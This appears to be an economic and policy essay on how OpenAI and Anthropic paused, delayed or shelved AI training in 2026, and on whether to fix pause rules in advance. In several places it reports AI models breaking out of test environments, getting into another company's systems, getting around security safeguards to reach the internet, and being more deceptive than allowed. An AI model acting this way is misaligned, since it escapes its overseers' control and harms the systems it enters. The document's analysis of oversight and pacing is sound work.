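In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then found signs that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the incident, might have hacking abilities that OpenAI's framework classes as Critical. On August 7, OpenAI told Axios that it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

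On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, reports that the company's largest planned run remained on hold. Other development continued. OpenAI used the pause to tighten access to its systems and build monitoring that should raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour. If staff can't rule out malice within another 30 minutes, they must pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

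By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the Critical level, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. It responded by requiring stronger safeguards and kept preparing the model for release.

Four days before OpenAI's announcement, its main rival, Anthropic, had said it would not have to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* presented this apparent contrast as a reversal of the companies' usual roles.

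Anthropic also paused some work after its models took unauthorised actions during security tests, in incidents it disclosed in July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. It stopped outside security tests of those models as well, and briefly stopped its own. Most of the training had resumed by the time Anthropic disclosed the pauses, around September 1, but some high-risk training environments stayed closed until staff had reviewed them or updated the monitoring tools.

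Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and each team had to meet set criteria before it could return. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that these moves began in April, so the July incidents can't have been the original reason for them.

Anthropic's August statement addressed whether growing capabilities required a pause, so it doesn't strictly contradict the pause that followed the incidents. But a rival who read it would have concluded that Anthropic had not slowed down. The pause may have made Anthropic's training safer, but it could have encouraged rivals to stop only if they knew about it.

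### September: calls to slow down, and a shelved model

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Within nine hours Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei proposed three steps:

- AI companies should give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
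- Democratic governments and the industry should control the pace of development together.
- The United States should seek an agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its limits on chip exports.

Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed. The option to wait in Gan's model has the same limit. Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted outside evaluators, and OpenAI's first group started work in November. If these evaluators are allowed to report what they see, they could show rivals whether a company has paused, much as Fudenberg and Koh suggested.

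Not everyone agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, their appeals were a bid for regulation that would protect them from competitors.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models that month after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On September 28, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

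On the same day, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

This is the closest any of the 2026 halts came to the failed test in the launch example. But OpenAI lost much less by abandoning the model than in the example, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. If most of the work on a failed version carries over to the next, the company loses only a few weeks. This carryover also raises Adner and Levinthal's worry about moving targets.

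### November: Anthropic delays its next model

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. According to the explanation quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and better security for its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

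Anthropic kept selling its existing models and announced no general halt to its research. It also adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable.

OpenAI didn't announce a matching delay. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay later that day, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

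Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China. But the AI Futures Project estimates that such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days if other research continues. The delay may therefore help more by allowing security work than by gaining time.

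### Delay, suspension or abandonment?

The table counts a halt as a delay, rather than a suspension, if the work had not yet started.

| Halt | Type | Reasoning it fits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Suspension | A short pause is worthwhile if it produces better monitoring |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned run | Delay | Step hazard comes from advancing, so a company should prepare before the step |
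| Anthropic stops high-risk training for several weeks | Suspension | A short pause is worthwhile if it produces better monitoring |
| OpenAI delays training its most powerful models | Delay | A failure of containment raises the estimated risk of the next step |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Abandonment of one version | A test has value only if the company acts on a failure |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining by at least six weeks | Delay | A company can spend part of its lead on safety |

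A company could have made any of these decisions without believing that its models were very dangerous. In the launch example, if the cost of a pause fell from 15 to 2 and the test were equally good, the probability of misalignment at which a pause becomes worthwhile would fall from 3.1 percent to 1.5 percent. A company that stops some of its training for two weeks might think the probability is 2 percent, or it might think the probability is 20 percent but fear that a longer pause would let a rival launch first.

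The timing also doesn't show whether the companies influenced each other. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped similar work within weeks of each other, which could mean that each was willing to match the other's pause. But both had just had similar incidents, so each might have paused anyway. Krieger could compare hundreds of drug projects, but there are only a few leading AI companies, and all of them heard about the July incidents.

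### Other possible motives

*Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an EconoTimes article from The Conversation, suggests several reasons why leading companies might benefit from a slowdown, whatever they believe about safety. Each reason leads to a slightly different prediction.

The article suggests that data and data centres are getting harder to obtain, and that a safety pause would be a convenient excuse for a plateau. Anthropic was paying high prices for short-term computing power at the time, so it had a use for any idle training chips. A shortage of computing power would explain why OpenAI held back its largest run. It explains less well why Anthropic singled out its riskiest training environments, or why it moved engineers to security, which doesn't free any chips. The release of stronger models in November also counts against a plateau.

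In August, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares. A short pause could reassure investors worried about incidents, but a long one would threaten the growth they were paying for, so the planned sales could have been a reason either to pause or to continue. Altman then said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, which is an expensive step to take just for appearances. Anthropic announced its November delay eleven days after its shares began trading, so it can't have been trying to win over buyers in the offering.

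Anthropic's support for safety measures could serve its own interests. Expensive safety standards would be harder for small companies to meet, and limits on chip exports would hold back Chinese ones. Voluntary restraint might also make a stricter law less likely, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a federal law that would broadly override state rules, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with regulations. In its policy, Anthropic also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork. A company that only wanted to protect itself would have little reason to take these positions.

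Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. In the earlier launch example, departures were a drawback of pausing, but if Freedman is right, continuing can also drive staff away.

A company can have all these motives at once, and one that sincerely fears misalignment will find it easier to pause if its idle chips have another use. A long pause while rivals carried on would be stronger evidence of sincerity, as would published conditions for restarting that outsiders could check. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down.

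### Should a company fix the rule in advance?

A company that waits for a warning before deciding whether to stop will make that decision when it has the most to lose by stopping. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government says it will never build flood defences for an empty plain. If people build houses there anyway, defending them becomes the government's best choice. People expect this, so they build. An AI company's staff and rivals may likewise doubt its promise to stop if they expect it to have too much to lose when the time comes.

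Discretion also lets a company use information it didn't have when it wrote the rule. In the launch example, the test wrongly fails a tenth of safe models. Under a fixed rule, the company abandons all of the models that fail, while with discretion it could investigate and launch some. It gains 100 from each safe model it clears but loses 1,000 from each misaligned one.

| Probability of misalignment before the test | Share of all models that are safe but fail | Share of all models that are misaligned and fail | Discretion pays if the company clears failed safe models more than |
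|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 4% | 4.2 times as often as misaligned ones |
| 10% | 9% | 8% | 8.9 times as often |
| 20% | 8% | 16% | 20 times as often |

At 5 percent, a company that clears half of the safe models that fail and a tenth of the misaligned models that fail gains 0.75 from using discretion. At 20 percent, it loses 12. Discretion is therefore most useful when a failure is probably a false alarm, and a fixed rule is safer when the company already has good reason to suspect the model.

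The events of 2026 support both fixed rules and discretion. OpenAI's fixed threshold for hacking abilities led it to slow Astra's development before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. But hacking ability is easier to measure than misalignment, for which companies have no comparable threshold. Anthropic's November delay was discretionary and came after the company had weakened its written commitments, which shows that a company can pause without a strict rule.

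A rule also gives limited protection if the company can rewrite it. Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause before the promise had forced it to stop for the benefit of rivals, and OpenAI began rewriting its framework as Astra approached the top threshold. There were good reasons to revise documents written when many of the dangers were theoretical. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or wants to avoid stopping. Anthropic publishes its changes and requires its board to approve them, which makes a weaker rule easier to notice but doesn't prevent the company from adopting one.

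### Amodei's proposals and pacing by safety cases

A law would be harder for a company to change than its own policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Under this proposal, governments could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

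Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is about a fifth as long. Models of races would predict this gap, because a law would make rivals wait too.

Amodei still opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. He argues that careful work can make the risks very small, and that a leading company's example can persuade others to adopt better practices. For instance, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's example also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that even its best practices are far from adequate.

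One popular way to decide how fast to develop AI is to require a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power companies already write them. If outside auditors found an AI company's safety case unconvincing, the company would have to halt development until it had answered their objections.

Alek Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that this approach would probably fail. Nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgment while under heavy pressure to approve. Companies might continue as before, but with an official endorsement. Westover also warns that auditors could treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety, or could block progress for so long that an adversary gets ahead.

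His other main objection is that checks before release come too late, because thieves can steal a company's methods or an unreleased model. He compares the plan to braking only at the edge of a cliff. This objection is weaker against OpenAI's proposal, which covers training as well as release. He also points out that rivals have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, and that a company shows it is serious by slowing down now, because that means giving something up.

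As a stopgap, Westover prefers simple limits set by law. For example, a law could bar companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research, or cap the computing power they use for that research. An inspector could check such limits without judging whether a model is aligned, but the limits would apply equally to safe and dangerous models.

The choice between safety cases and fixed waits depends on whether tests or safety research is more reliable. In the launch example, a pause for testing is worthwhile only if the test catches more than about a quarter of misaligned models. A fixed wait needs no test, but it still lowers the payoff by 15. If the probability of misalignment starts at 5 percent, the wait is worthwhile only if safety work lowers that probability to below about 3.6 percent.
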